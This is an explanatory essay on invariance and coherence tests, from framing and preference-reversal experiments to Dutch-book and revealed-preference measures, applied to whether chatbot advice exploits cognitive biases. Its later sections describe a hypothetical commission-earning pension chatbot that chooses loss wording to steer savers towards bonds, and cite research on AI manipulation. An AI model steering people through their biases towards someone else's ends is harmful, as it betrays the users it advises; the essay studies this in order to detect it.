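# Invariance and coherence tests for whether AI advice exploits cognitive biases

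## Judging advice when nobody knows the right answer

Invariance and coherence tests check whether a person's choices stay the same when only the presentation of the facts changes. Psychologists developed these tests to study how people make decisions. They are relevant to AI because people now take advice from chatbots, often on questions where no one can look up the correct answer afterwards.

### A choice that nobody can mark

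Suppose a man of sixty has prostate cancer that has not spread beyond the prostate. He can have surgery to remove the prostate, have radiotherapy, or leave the cancer untreated and go for regular checks, which doctors call active monitoring. He describes his case to a chatbot and asks what he should do.

The evidence on his question is unusually good. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men in the United Kingdom had a blood test for signs of prostate cancer. Doctors diagnosed localised cancer in 2,664 of them, and researchers in the ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 of those men to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. *Fifteen-year outcomes after monitoring, surgery, or radiotherapy for prostate cancer* reports that, after a median of fifteen years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the monitoring group, 2.2% of the surgery group and 2.9% of the radiotherapy group. Differences of that size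 could easily be chance. The review *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* reports that the cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 9.4%, 4.7% and 5.0% respectively. *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring* summarises patients' reports from the first six years, in which surgery did more damage than monitoring to sexual function and continence, and radiotherapy did more damage than monitoring to sexual and bowel function.

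Suppose the chatbot recommends surgery and the man has the operation. It may take fifteen years to learn how he fares, and even then his outcome will be little evidence of whether the advice was good, since about 97 in every 100 men did not die of the disease whichever option they were randomly assigned. He will also never learn what would have happened to him under monitoring.

A bigger trial would not settle the matter either. It would give more exact rates, but it could not say what the rates are worth to him. Going by ProtecT, surgery spares about five men in a hundred a spreading cancer and leaves more of them with leaking urine or without a sex life. Some men would take that exchange at once and others would refuse it, and neither group need have misunderstood anything. (The rates themselves may not fit him. The review warns that over a third of the men in the trial had intermediate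 or high-risk disease, and that their monitoring relied mainly on blood tests, without the scans that doctors use today.)

A 30-year-old woman who asks a chatbot to pick her pension fund has no known right answer to check the advice against. She will not see the result until she retires, and it depends on markets that no adviser controls. The better fund for her also depends on how much she would mind a bad decade to get a larger expected sum.

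These two people lack a ground truth, meaning an independent record of the correct answer or best choice against which to score the decision. Other uses of AI have one. If a program classifies a mole in a photograph as harmless, a laboratory can examine the tissue to check. With enough moles, researchers can count the program's errors and, separately, how often doctors went wrong because they followed it. Nobody can do that count for the man with prostate cancer, and many of the questions people want advice on are more like his than like the mole.

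"AI advice" here means anything an AI system gives a person who then makes the decision. It may be a recommendation ("have the operation"), a number (a 4.7% chance that the cancer spreads), an explanation of how the treatments differ, or an hour-long conversation. The term excludes systems that act by themselves, such as one that moves someone's pension savings without asking.

Advice always has a particular wording, order and scale. These make up the presentation of the problem, as distinct from its content. For example, a chatbot can tell a man choosing between surgery and monitoring that 3 in 100 men under monitoring died of their cancer, or that 97 in 100 did not. If he would choose surgery after reading one statement and monitoring after reading the other, the wording has changed his decision. Fact-checking would not reveal this, because both statements are true.

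### Two experiments on presentation

One of the best-known findings of research on cognitive biases is that people do respond to wording in this way. A cognitive bias is a tendency to err in a predictable direction, unlike carelessness, which scatters answers in all directions. The "heuristics and biases" research tradition, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman led from the early 1970s, holds that people answer hard questions using a few rules of thumb (the heuristics), which mostly serve them well but sometimes produce large, systematic errors.

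The tradition's most famous demonstration is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used short classroom questionnaires to ask students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of them. Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes counted in deaths. Under the certain programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose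 the certain programme.

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the two questionnaires describe the same pair of programmes. Yet the share of students choosing the safe programme fell by 50 percentage points from one version to the other. Each student saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. But if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they seen the other version. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

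Their explanation relies on the reference point, the state a person treats as neutral. The word "saved" makes 600 deaths the reference point, so each survivor counts as a gain, while the word "die" makes zero deaths the reference point, so each death counts as a loss. Each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before, just as going from 10 to 20 dollars feels like a bigger change than going from 110 to 120. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, so people choose the sure option, but the certain death of 400 feels worse than a two-thirds chance that 600 die, so they choose the gamble.

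The disease problem has no ground truth, and the experiment does not need any. Both programmes save 200 lives on average, so the choice between them depends on how one feels about gambling with lives. Tversky and Kahneman compare the situation to a walk in the mountains. If one peak looks taller from here and the other looks taller from further along the path, you know that at least one impression is wrong, "even when you have no access to the correct answer". They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because preferences have no objective standard like the measurable height of a mountain. They suppose that people would want their preferences not to depend on the wording, but say it is not obvious which of the two preferences in the disease problem a person ought to give up.

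The disease problem changed how the options were described. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had already found that changing how people give their answer can be enough to reverse their preferences. Their paper *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) used pairs of bets with nearly equal average value. In one pair, the "P bet" (P for probability) gave a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar, for an average gain of 3.95 dollars. The "dollar bet" gave a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars, for an average gain of 3.94 dollars. The experimenters asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

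A person who would rather play the P bet ought to want more money for it. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) later put the higher price on the dollar bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. Carelessness does not explain this, because careless people would also make the opposite switch, choosing the dollar bet and pricing the P bet higher. The opposite switch made up about 3% of all responses, compared with more than 42% for the switch the experimenters had predicted.

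These students were gambling with imaginary money, and one could suspect that they did not try very hard. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore moved the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and 44 volunteers played with their own cash. The pricing rule made honesty the best policy. The dealer spun a roulette wheel to get an offer and bought the bet if the offer reached the player's price, so a player who named a false price could only do worse by it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, counted these responses to the bets that favoured the player:

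| | Priced the P bet higher | Priced the dollar bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet (229 times) | 44 | 185 |
| Chose the dollar bet (255 times) | 25 | 230 |

In 81% of the cases where players had picked the P bet, they then asked more for the dollar bet. The stakes were modest (most games used chips worth five cents, and the largest loss was $82.75), so the result cannot show what people would do with their life savings, but it is hard to blame the reversals on boredom or play money. The casino game also included bets that lose money on average. For these, the opposite pattern appeared, as the experimenters had predicted: players who had chosen the dollar bet usually priced it as the worse of the two. This is evidence against the idea that players asked high prices for the dollar bets just because they preferred playing to selling.

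Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to the form in which people have to answer. Someone asked to price a bet starts from the amount to be won, which is already a sum of money, and then lowers it to allow for the odds, usually by too little. The prize acts as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. When people simply choose between bets, the prize doesn't anchor them in this way, and they give more weight to the odds.

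Some people give up the inconsistency once they see it. After a real-money round of the 1971 experiment, the experimenter tried to talk 11 of the 14 participating students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when he showed them a cycle of trades that would have drained their winnings. The other two refused to change either answer, insisting that both expressed what they felt. People disagree about whether those two were making a mistake.

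### Correspondence and coherence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond called these two standards correspondence and coherence. Correspondence is the fit between a judgment and the fact it is about, as when a forecaster predicts rain and it rains. Coherence is the fit among a person's judgments. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes Hammond's remark that in research on coherence "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact".

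The man with prostate cancer illustrates both coherence and correspondence. Suppose he believes that he has a 70% chance of keeping his continence after surgery and a 50% chance of losing it. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least one of them is wrong, and anybody can see this without knowing anything about surgery. Finding out which one is wrong requires checking correspondence, using records of what happened to men like him. If he instead says 20% and 80%, the figures cohere but may still be far from the truth. Failing a coherence test therefore proves that there is an error, but passing one proves little about whether the figures are accurate.

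Preferences are even harder to check than beliefs, because no fact makes it true or false that continence matters more than a lower risk of spread. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, quotes another researcher's claim that preferences "have no correspondence criteria". Polonioli thinks this holds only if correspondence means factual accuracy. Later writers have used the word to cover speed, economy of effort and even biological fitness, and he would rather ask whether people follow the rules of rational choice or whether they reach their goals. For advice, the question about goals surely matters most to the person who asked. But an outsider testing a chatbot does not know this man's goals or how he ranks them, and cannot follow him for fifteen years to see whether he reached them.

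Testing for coherence requires much less. The tester needs two answers, from one person or from two similar groups, and a reason why the answers should agree. In the disease problem, the reason is that 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead. With the bets, it is that people should not set a lower selling price on the bet they prefer. The tester doesn't need to know which answer is right or wait for an outcome, but does need to state exactly when answers should agree and how much disagreement is more than chance.

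Whether advice looks good can also depend on the standard used to judge it. Hammond argued, in Dunwoody's summary, that people often look incompetent on tests of coherence but well adapted on tests of accuracy. A chatbot might also make people's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Dunwoody reports that Katsikopoulos made a similar argument about engineering design, where greater coherence does not guarantee greater correspondence.

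A choice that changes with the wording may not be the adviser's doing. The students in the 1981 study had no adviser, and their choices still shifted by 50 points when a few words on a questionnaire changed. So if a man who has consulted a chatbot picks surgery under one wording and monitoring under another, he might have done the same after reading a leaflet. The chatbot may have had no effect, or it may have made him more or less sensitive to the wording. It may also have given him only the wording that pushes him towards a treatment somebody else wants to sell. An observer would see the same change in each case, so the change alone doesn't show what the chatbot did.

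## The conditions that choices should satisfy and how violations are measured

A tester who claims that two answers ought to agree needs a rule that says so. For most of the tests in this field the rule is invariance, which Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call "the invariance criterion of rational choice". Write C for the content of a decision problem (the options, their outcomes and the probabilities) and f for its presentation. If c(C, f) stands for the option a person picks, invariance requires that

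c(C, f) = c(C, g)

whenever f and g present the same content. The kinds of invariance differ in what the tester changes between f and g.

### Conditions on choices

Description invariance covers changes in wording and units. A chatbot comparing two phone contracts can give their prices per month or per year (£30 or £360, for example), and the person should pick the same contract either way. The condition also covers gain and loss wordings, such as 97 in 100 men surviving and 3 in 100 dying.

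Procedure invariance requires that a person's preference stay the same however she is asked to state it. If she picks option A over option B when a chatbot asks her to choose, she should not name a higher price for B when it asks what each is worth to her. The gamblers in Las Vegas violated this condition.

Order invariance is simpler. A man reading about surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring should pick the same treatment whichever of them the chatbot lists first.

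Reference-point invariance requires that a choice depend on where each option leaves a person, not on the state she treats as neutral. If switching between two pension funds is free, a new saver who learns from a chatbot that she is in fund A and may move to B should end up in the same fund as if she had started in B. This condition overlaps with description invariance because wording can shift the reference point, as it did in the disease problem. Advice may also shift it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker for whom the recommendation becomes the reference point, such as a judge who is reluctant to overrule an algorithm that recommends jail. In the model, such a judge follows the algorithm more often than one who treats its recommendation only as information.

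Regularity concerns menus. Here the content does change, because the tester adds an option, and the condition is that the share of people choosing an existing option must not rise. Write P(x | S) for the share who choose x from the menu S. Then

P(x | S) ≥ P(x | T)

whenever x is in S and the longer menu T contains everything in S. If 40% of people choose the cheaper of two broadband plans that a chatbot lists, at most 40% should choose it once the chatbot lists a third. The reason lies in a condition on individuals that economists call contraction independence: someone who picks x from a long menu should still pick it from any shorter menu that contains it. If everybody chooses like this, all the people who pick x from the long menu would also pick it from the short one, so the long menu cannot give x the larger share. Testers often add a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than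 another in at least one respect and better in none, because hardly anyone has a reason to want it.

An AI adviser can break contraction independence just by misunderstanding the menu. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal, because the AI interprets "economics" too broadly. The paper proposes a weaker condition that allows for such misreadings. If the AI recommends x from a short menu and also from a long menu that contains the short one, it must recommend x from every menu in between. The recommendation from the short menu shows that the AI counts x among the available options, so overlooking x cannot explain a different answer from a middle-sized menu.

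In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman say that people obey invariance when they can easily see that it applies, and often violate it otherwise. A person who sees both wordings side by side will probably notice that they are equivalent, so many experiments give the two versions to separate groups or let some time pass between them.

### Finding errors without an answer key

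The idea of testing AI models in this way, on questions where nobody knows the truth, goes back to Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Their scheme needs two relations. The tester looks for a relation P between some inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a relation Q between the unknown true answers y₁, …, yₙ, such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

The tester then gives the model the inputs and checks whether its outputs satisfy Q. If they do not, at least one output must be wrong.

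For example, a team cannot win the football World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40%, one of its forecasts is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Invariance is the special case in which P means that the inputs are equivalent and Q means that the answers match.

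Software engineers already had a version of this called metamorphic testing, which checks whether a logical relation holds across several runs of a program. Fluri and colleagues present their work as metamorphic testing applied where humans cannot know the truth, not just where it is hard to find out.

The first test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect who is winning. The test compared Leela's evaluations of 200,000 such positions before and after these changes, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%, though a beginner could have spotted these larger errors.

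GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did worse on forecasts. Its probabilities for an event and its negation summed to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100% in 10.9% of 175 pairs. When Fluri and colleagues asked for one probability in several paraphrases, the answers differed by more than 20 points for 12.5% of 104 questions. A model's answers also vary when the wording stays fixed, so they asked it the identical question four times. This randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies. Tests on people need the same control, since a person may also answer the same question differently on two days, and only inconsistency beyond that variation is a violation.

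The relation Q need not be equality. In a test of bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues made suspects' criminal records better or worse and changed nothing else. In 78 of 1,560 cases, GPT-3.5, an older model, refused bail to a suspect but would have granted it if the record had been worse. We can tell that something is wrong in these cases without deciding who deserves bail.

They admit that some of their paraphrases may have described slightly different events, even though they checked them by hand.

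*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting tests to ten logical relations and gave them a common unit. The 2023 score for negation was the difference between 100% and the sum of the two probabilities, so 50% and 60% scored the same as 89% and 1%. The new score is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a simulated market. The market's rules make this profit larger for errors near 0% and 100%. By the paper's formula, it is about 1 cent for the first pair and nearly 6 cents for the second. A check fails if the profit is at least 1 cent, a threshold that leaves some room for noise.

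On questions whose answers had since become known, more consistent forecasters were also more accurate on the whole. The link was strongest for a check on conditional probabilities, which requires that the chance of A times the chance of B given A equal the chance of both. Across models, failures on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecast error on one set of questions. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on that set and −0.36 on another, so passing a single check can be a poor guide to accuracy. Part of the link arises because better models tend to do better at everything.

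Paleka and colleagues found that adjusting a model's forecasts to pass one consistency check did not reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks. Earlier, Fluri and colleagues had told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. The rate of large failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster can pass both the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question.

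### The largest guaranteed loss

Any list of checks may be incomplete. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using theorems from decision theory that cover every possible check of a given kind. For probabilities, this is Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem.

De Finetti treats a probability as a price. If a woman thinks an event has a 60% chance, she should regard £60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at her own prices that loses her money whatever happens. The Dutch book theorem states that no such set exists if and only if her probabilities all fit a single probability distribution.

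Suppose that, after talking to a chatbot, a saver thinks there is a 60% chance that her pension fund will beat inflation over the next ten years and a 55% chance that it won't. She should then be willing to pay £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if the fund beats inflation, and £55 for a ticket that pays £100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for £115. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses £15 however the fund performs.

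To compare people, the tester needs the largest guaranteed loss per pound staked. Let b₁ and b₂ be the bookmaker's stakes on the event and on its negation, with a negative stake meaning that he sells her the ticket. His profit is

- 0.40 b₁ − 0.55 b₂ if the event happens
- −0.60 b₁ + 0.45 b₂ if it does not.

He chooses the stakes that make the smaller of these profits as large as possible, subject to |b₁| + |b₂| ≤ 1. The best stakes are b₁ = b₂ = −0.5, which earn him 0.075 in both cases. This is the same £15, divided by the £200 that the two tickets could pay. The figure also measures how far her probabilities are from making sense. The nearest pair that adds up to 100% is 52.5% and 47.5%, each 7.5 points from what she said. If she had said 60% and 40%, the largest guaranteed loss would have been zero.

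This problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. With more events, the tester writes one profit line for each possible combination of events. Nobody has to place a bet, because the loss is only a unit for measuring incoherence.

### Purchases that go round in a circle

Purchases don't have to add up the way probabilities do, so a test of purchases has to look for a different kind of conflict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the economics behind such tests from Paul Samuelson in 1938 to the theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 and the testing procedures Hal Varian set out in 1982.

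If a person buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have left her with money to spare. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of such preferences that contains a strict one.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot each month how to spend £100 on exercise. In January a swim costs £5 and a yoga class £10, and she buys 4 swims and 8 classes. In February the prices are swapped, and she buys 10 swims and no classes.

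| | Cost in January | Cost in February |
|---|---|---|
| 4 swims and 8 classes (bought in January) | £100 | £80 |
| 10 swims (bought in February) | £50 | £100 |

In January she chose the mixture when she could have had the 10 swims for £50, and in February she chose the 10 swims when she could have had the mixture for £80. If she always prefers more swims and classes to fewer, no fixed ranking of the bundles explains both purchases.

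Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such a circle is. It counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent, and it is the largest e at which no circle remains. The bundle she rejected in January cost 50% of her spending, and the one she rejected in February cost 80%. Once e drops below 0.8, the February comparison no longer counts and the circle is broken, so her index is 0.8. Purchases that satisfy GARP score 1. (Andrews notes that the index can also be 1 when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Drawing prices at random makes such ties very unlikely.)

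Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, doubts the common reading of an index of 0.8 as a person wasting 20% of her money. With his numbers, which this example uses, she could have bought January's bundle in February and February's in January, and got the same goods for £130 instead of £200, a saving of 35%. Waste also implies that she could have reached the same satisfaction for less, but no measure of satisfaction fits her purchases. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index under a more careful reading. An index of 0.8 means, roughly, that she could have had stable tastes under which nothing costing less than 80% of her spending would have been better than what she bought. Echenique recommends similar wording, but he objects to using the index to rank people by how rational they are.

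Perfect scores are rare. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed portfolio choices that 154 people made without an AI adviser, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP completely. A high score is informative only if the test is hard to pass by chance. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 25 budgets per test and checked them on simulated subjects who chose at random, 99.9% of whom violated GARP.

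Chen and colleagues gave these budgets to GPT-3.5 and to 347 people. The model's average index was at least 0.997 in each of four kinds of decision, against 0.963 to 0.985 for the people. They then kept the budgets the same but stated each price as the points needed for one unit of a good, instead of the units that one point would buy. The model's average fell from 0.998 to 0.901 for risky investments, and from 0.997 to 0.698 for dividing money with a stranger. People's scores also fell, but by less. So an adviser can look almost perfectly coherent under one presentation and much less coherent under an equivalent one. Results also differ between models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four language models with people and found Qwen more consistent than people when dividing money with others, and Llama less consistent than people when taking risks.

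### What a pass proves

According to Afriat's theorem, anyone who always buys what she likes best satisfies GARP, and any finite set of purchases that satisfies GARP can be explained by a stable set of tastes. Andrews concludes that passing the test "exhausts" what this standard of rationality implies for the data. If 25 purchases satisfy GARP, no further analysis of those purchases can show that the buyer lacked stable tastes. Similarly, if a set of probabilities has a guaranteed loss of zero, no further analysis of those probabilities can show that they are incoherent. The ten forecasting checks are not exhaustive in this way, because a forecaster could pass all ten and fail an eleventh.

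This claim is strong, but it covers only the 25 observed purchases, and a 26th could still complete a circle. The tester also has to choose the standard, and under some standards, behaviour that many people find sensible counts as a violation. For example, subjective expected utility, one of the stricter standards Andrews discusses, rules out preferring known odds to unknown odds.

His main warning is that coherence does not make an objective good. A model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims, and a chatbot that always recommended the fund with the highest commission would be consistent. Checking whether the recommendations suit the person is not fully sufficient either. Kops and Tsakas show that an AI's recommendations can all agree with what a person wants while the preferences behind them differ from hers, and the difference may appear only on a menu that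 nobody has tried.

### Testing a person who has an adviser

Fluri, Andrews and the others designed these tests for a model on its own. A tester can ask a model the same question thousands of times in fresh conversations, but a person remembers her first answer and may repeat it just to be consistent. To avoid this, the tester shows each presentation to a separate group of people. The tester then measures the presentation effect, which is the share choosing an option under one presentation minus the share choosing it under an equivalent one. This doesn't show which individuals would have switched. Dutch book and GARP tests still need several answers from the same person.

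Presentation can also affect a choice at two points, because the person words the question and the chatbot words the reply. Andrews would fault a model for changing its answer when a problem is reworded or reordered. But a chatbot might recommend the same fund for both wordings of a question while describing the risk as a possible loss in one reply and as a forgone gain in the other. A test of its recommendations would show no violation, even though the person might choose differently depending on the reply. The tester therefore needs a record of the question, the reply and the final choice.

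That final choice usually combines the person's own initial choice with the AI's advice. In an experiment with 400 Korean pension savers, those who revised their portfolios typically made about half the change the AI suggested (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*).

Combining a person's own choices with those made by her adviser can create a violation that neither set contains alone. Suppose the woman in the exercise example decided for herself in January and followed the chatbot in February. A single purchase cannot form a circle, but the two together score 0.8. Echenique makes a similar point with two imaginary shoppers who each have two personalities with different tastes. Alice follows one personality in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period, and both score 0.8. So the index would not show how often a person had deferred to her adviser. Andrews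 recommends giving a model one role and testing its consistency within that role. The equivalent for people is to collect a set of choices that one person made either all with advice or all without it.

Another reason not to mix advised and unadvised choices is that good advice contains facts that can justify a different choice. Someone who learns that her fund charges twice what she thought has good reason to change her mind, so a change of choice after advice is not by itself a violation. The tester therefore measures the difference in violation, which is the presentation effect among people with AI advice minus the presentation effect among people without it.

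Agreement between people does not show that their choices satisfy invariance. If a chatbot pushed everyone towards surgery under one wording and towards monitoring under another, people who saw the same wording would all agree, but the choices would still violate invariance. *(De)Noise* (2024) examines how algorithmic aids affect the consistency of decisions across people, and notes that little earlier work had studied this.

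In the table below, "chance" means the variation that appears when the same people, or similar groups, answer an identical version twice.

| Condition | What the tester changes | What the tester measures | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description invariance | Gain or loss wording; cost per month or per year | Share choosing an option under one version minus the share under the other | A difference larger than chance |
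| Procedure invariance | Asking for a choice or for a price | Share who choose A but price B higher, and share who choose B but price A higher | More reversals than chance, especially if most go in one direction |
| Order invariance | The order in which the options appear | Share choosing an option when it comes first minus the share when it comes last | A difference larger than chance |
| Reference-point invariance | The starting position, with the final outcomes held fixed | Share ending up with an option from one start minus the share from the other | A difference larger than chance |
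| Regularity | Adding an option to the menu | Share choosing an existing option from the longer menu minus the share from the shorter one | A rise larger than chance; a fall is allowed |
| Coherent probabilities | Asking about logically related events, such as an event and its negation | Largest guaranteed loss per unit staked | A loss above zero by more than chance |
| Generalised axiom of revealed preference | Prices and budgets | Critical cost efficiency index | An index below 1 by more than chance |

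## The argument from an inconsistent choice to an exploited bias

Suppose a tester finds that people who use a pension chatbot buy different funds depending on how it words the same figures. The company behind the chatbot earns a commission on one of the funds, and a newspaper accuses it of exploiting savers' fear of losing money. The newspaper may be right, but it needs four premises to get there:

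1. The two presentations give the person the same relevant information.
2. Choices differ between the presentations by more than chance.
3. The advice causes the difference or makes it larger.
4. The shift serves an end other than the person's own.

If both wordings give the same information, savers were not reacting to a fact that only one of them revealed, though it is often harder than it looks to establish that the information is the same. A difference that exceeds chance also rules out luck. But both conditions could hold for savers who never used the chatbot, or for a chatbot that nobody profits from. The charge of exploitation therefore also requires showing how the adviser contributed to the shift and whom the shift benefits.

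### Susceptibility, transmission, amplification and exploitation

Suppose savers are choosing between a share fund and a bond fund. The share fund lost money in 5 of the last 20 years, which can also be described as 15 of the last 20 years without a loss. Some savers have no chatbot and read one of these descriptions on a printed sheet. Of those who read about years without a loss, 60% pick the share fund, compared with 50% of those who read about losses. If the samples are large enough to rule out chance, premises 1 and 2 hold. It follows that these savers are susceptible, meaning that wording affects what they choose in this problem, but nothing follows about any adviser.

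People's susceptibility to bias can look like an effect of the advice they received. Suppose a chatbot gives every saver the same neutral table, but savers whose annual pension letter dwelt on losses still buy more bonds than savers whose letter did not. The letter caused this difference, and the chatbot failed to undo it.

Transmission occurs when advice carries a bias from elsewhere into the choice without adding to it. The hard case is a well-meaning adviser that repeats the user's own loss wording. A woman asks how often the share fund has lost money, the chatbot accurately replies that it did so in 5 years out of 20, and she buys bonds. If she had asked how often the fund avoided a loss, it would have replied 15 years out of 20, and she would have bought shares. If a tester assigns the wording of the question at random and finds a gap of 10 points between the choices made under the two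 wordings, the same as with the printed sheet, then the chatbot has not changed the gap compared with no advice. But if another chatbot states both figures however the saver asks, and the gap among its users is only 2 points, then repeating the user's words preserves 8 of the 10 points compared with that chatbot. Anyone who claims that advice caused a presentation effect therefore has to say what the advice is being compared with.

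The wording of a question affects the advice language models give. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and gave seven models the same probabilities framed as gains and as losses. The category of recommendation changed in 32.4% of complete groups of prompts, a larger effect than the ordinary variation between repeated answers. Most of the changes involved uncertainty, and direct reversals were less common. Putting the probabilities into a standard form greatly reduced the effect. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that nine other models were also sensitive to slanted phrasing, but some of its prompts insert a slanted premise, which adds a claim as well as changing the wording. Both results concern what models write, not whether people then choose differently.

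Amplification is advice that enlarges a presentation effect, whether or not anyone gains from it. If 70% of the chatbot's users pick the share fund under one wording and 40% under the other, the effect is 30 points, compared with 10 points with the printed sheet. The difference in violation is 20 points, and premise 3 holds. This is not evidence of bad faith, because the chatbot might belong to a charity that earns nothing from either fund, and its replies might enlarge the effect just by repeating the saver's preferred figure three times.

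Now suppose the company earns a commission on bonds, and its chatbot picks the loss wording because that wording sells them. This is exploitation: advice that moves a person's choice by way of a cognitive bias and towards an end other than the person's own. The woman who asked about losses might get exactly the same reply from the seller's chatbot as from the well-meaning one, so nobody could tell them apart by reading it. They differ in what they would have written if she had asked about years without a loss, or if the company had earned its commission on shares. (A seller's chatbot that gave everybody the loss wording might leave no inconsistency for a test to find. The four premises are enough to establish exploitation, but exploitation can occur without them.)

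The definition excludes a chatbot that lies about the fund's record. The lie serves the seller, but it relies on a false claim, which fact-checking can catch. It also excludes a chatbot that stresses losses to help a man stick to a savings plan he asked for, because the goal is his own. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that one might call such paternalistic nudges beneficial manipulation, but could also argue that they do harm by overriding a person's deliberation.

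Many definitions of manipulation stress secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. A chatbot that discloses its commission on bonds and then describes the user's options in terms of losses may fall outside that definition, but it can still exploit people. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also warn against tying manipulation too closely to secrecy, and give guilt trips as a counterexample.

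### How much error a reversal proves

Premises 1 and 2 do not reveal the right choice for anyone, but they do set a minimum on how often people choose wrongly.

To find this minimum, suppose that each person has a fixed preference between options A and B, and call a choice an error if it goes against that preference. Let q be the share of people who really prefer A, which nobody knows. Under one presentation, a share p₁ choose A. Choosing A by mistake raises p₁ and choosing B by mistake lowers it, so

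p₁ − q = (share who wrongly choose A) − (share who wrongly choose B).

The error rate e₁ is the sum of these two shares, and the sum can't be smaller than the difference. So e₁ ≥ |p₁ − q|, and likewise e₂ ≥ |p₂ − q| under the other presentation. Adding these gives

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − q| + |p₂ − q| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

The last step holds because the distance from p₁ to p₂ through q is at least the direct distance between them. The mean error rate is therefore at least half the presentation effect, whatever the value of the unknown q.

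In the disease problem, 72% of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% did when they read about deaths. Leaving sampling error aside, the shares of the two groups that chose against their own preference add up to at least 50%, so their mean is at least 25%. The data don't show which answers were errors. If 72% preferred the certain programme, it is possible that nobody who read about lives saved chose wrongly and half of those who read about deaths did. If 47% preferred it, at least a quarter of each group chose wrongly.

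The result assumes that each student preferred one programme before seeing the question. A student who didn't care which programme went ahead made no error with either answer, and one who formed a preference only in response to the question had no earlier preference to contradict. The result also assumes that q is the same in both groups, which random assignment ensures apart from chance differences.

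The real error rate can be much higher than this minimum, because people who would switch in opposite directions cancel out. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, treats the gap between two shares as the proportion of moral judgments that the wording determines, but it is only the smallest proportion that fits the data. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups is not enough to estimate the extent of such effects accurately, and they tested the same people under both versions.

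If the two shares are equal, the minimum is zero and any error rate is possible. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses a similar asymmetry between disagreement and agreement to evaluate AI classifiers without an answer key.

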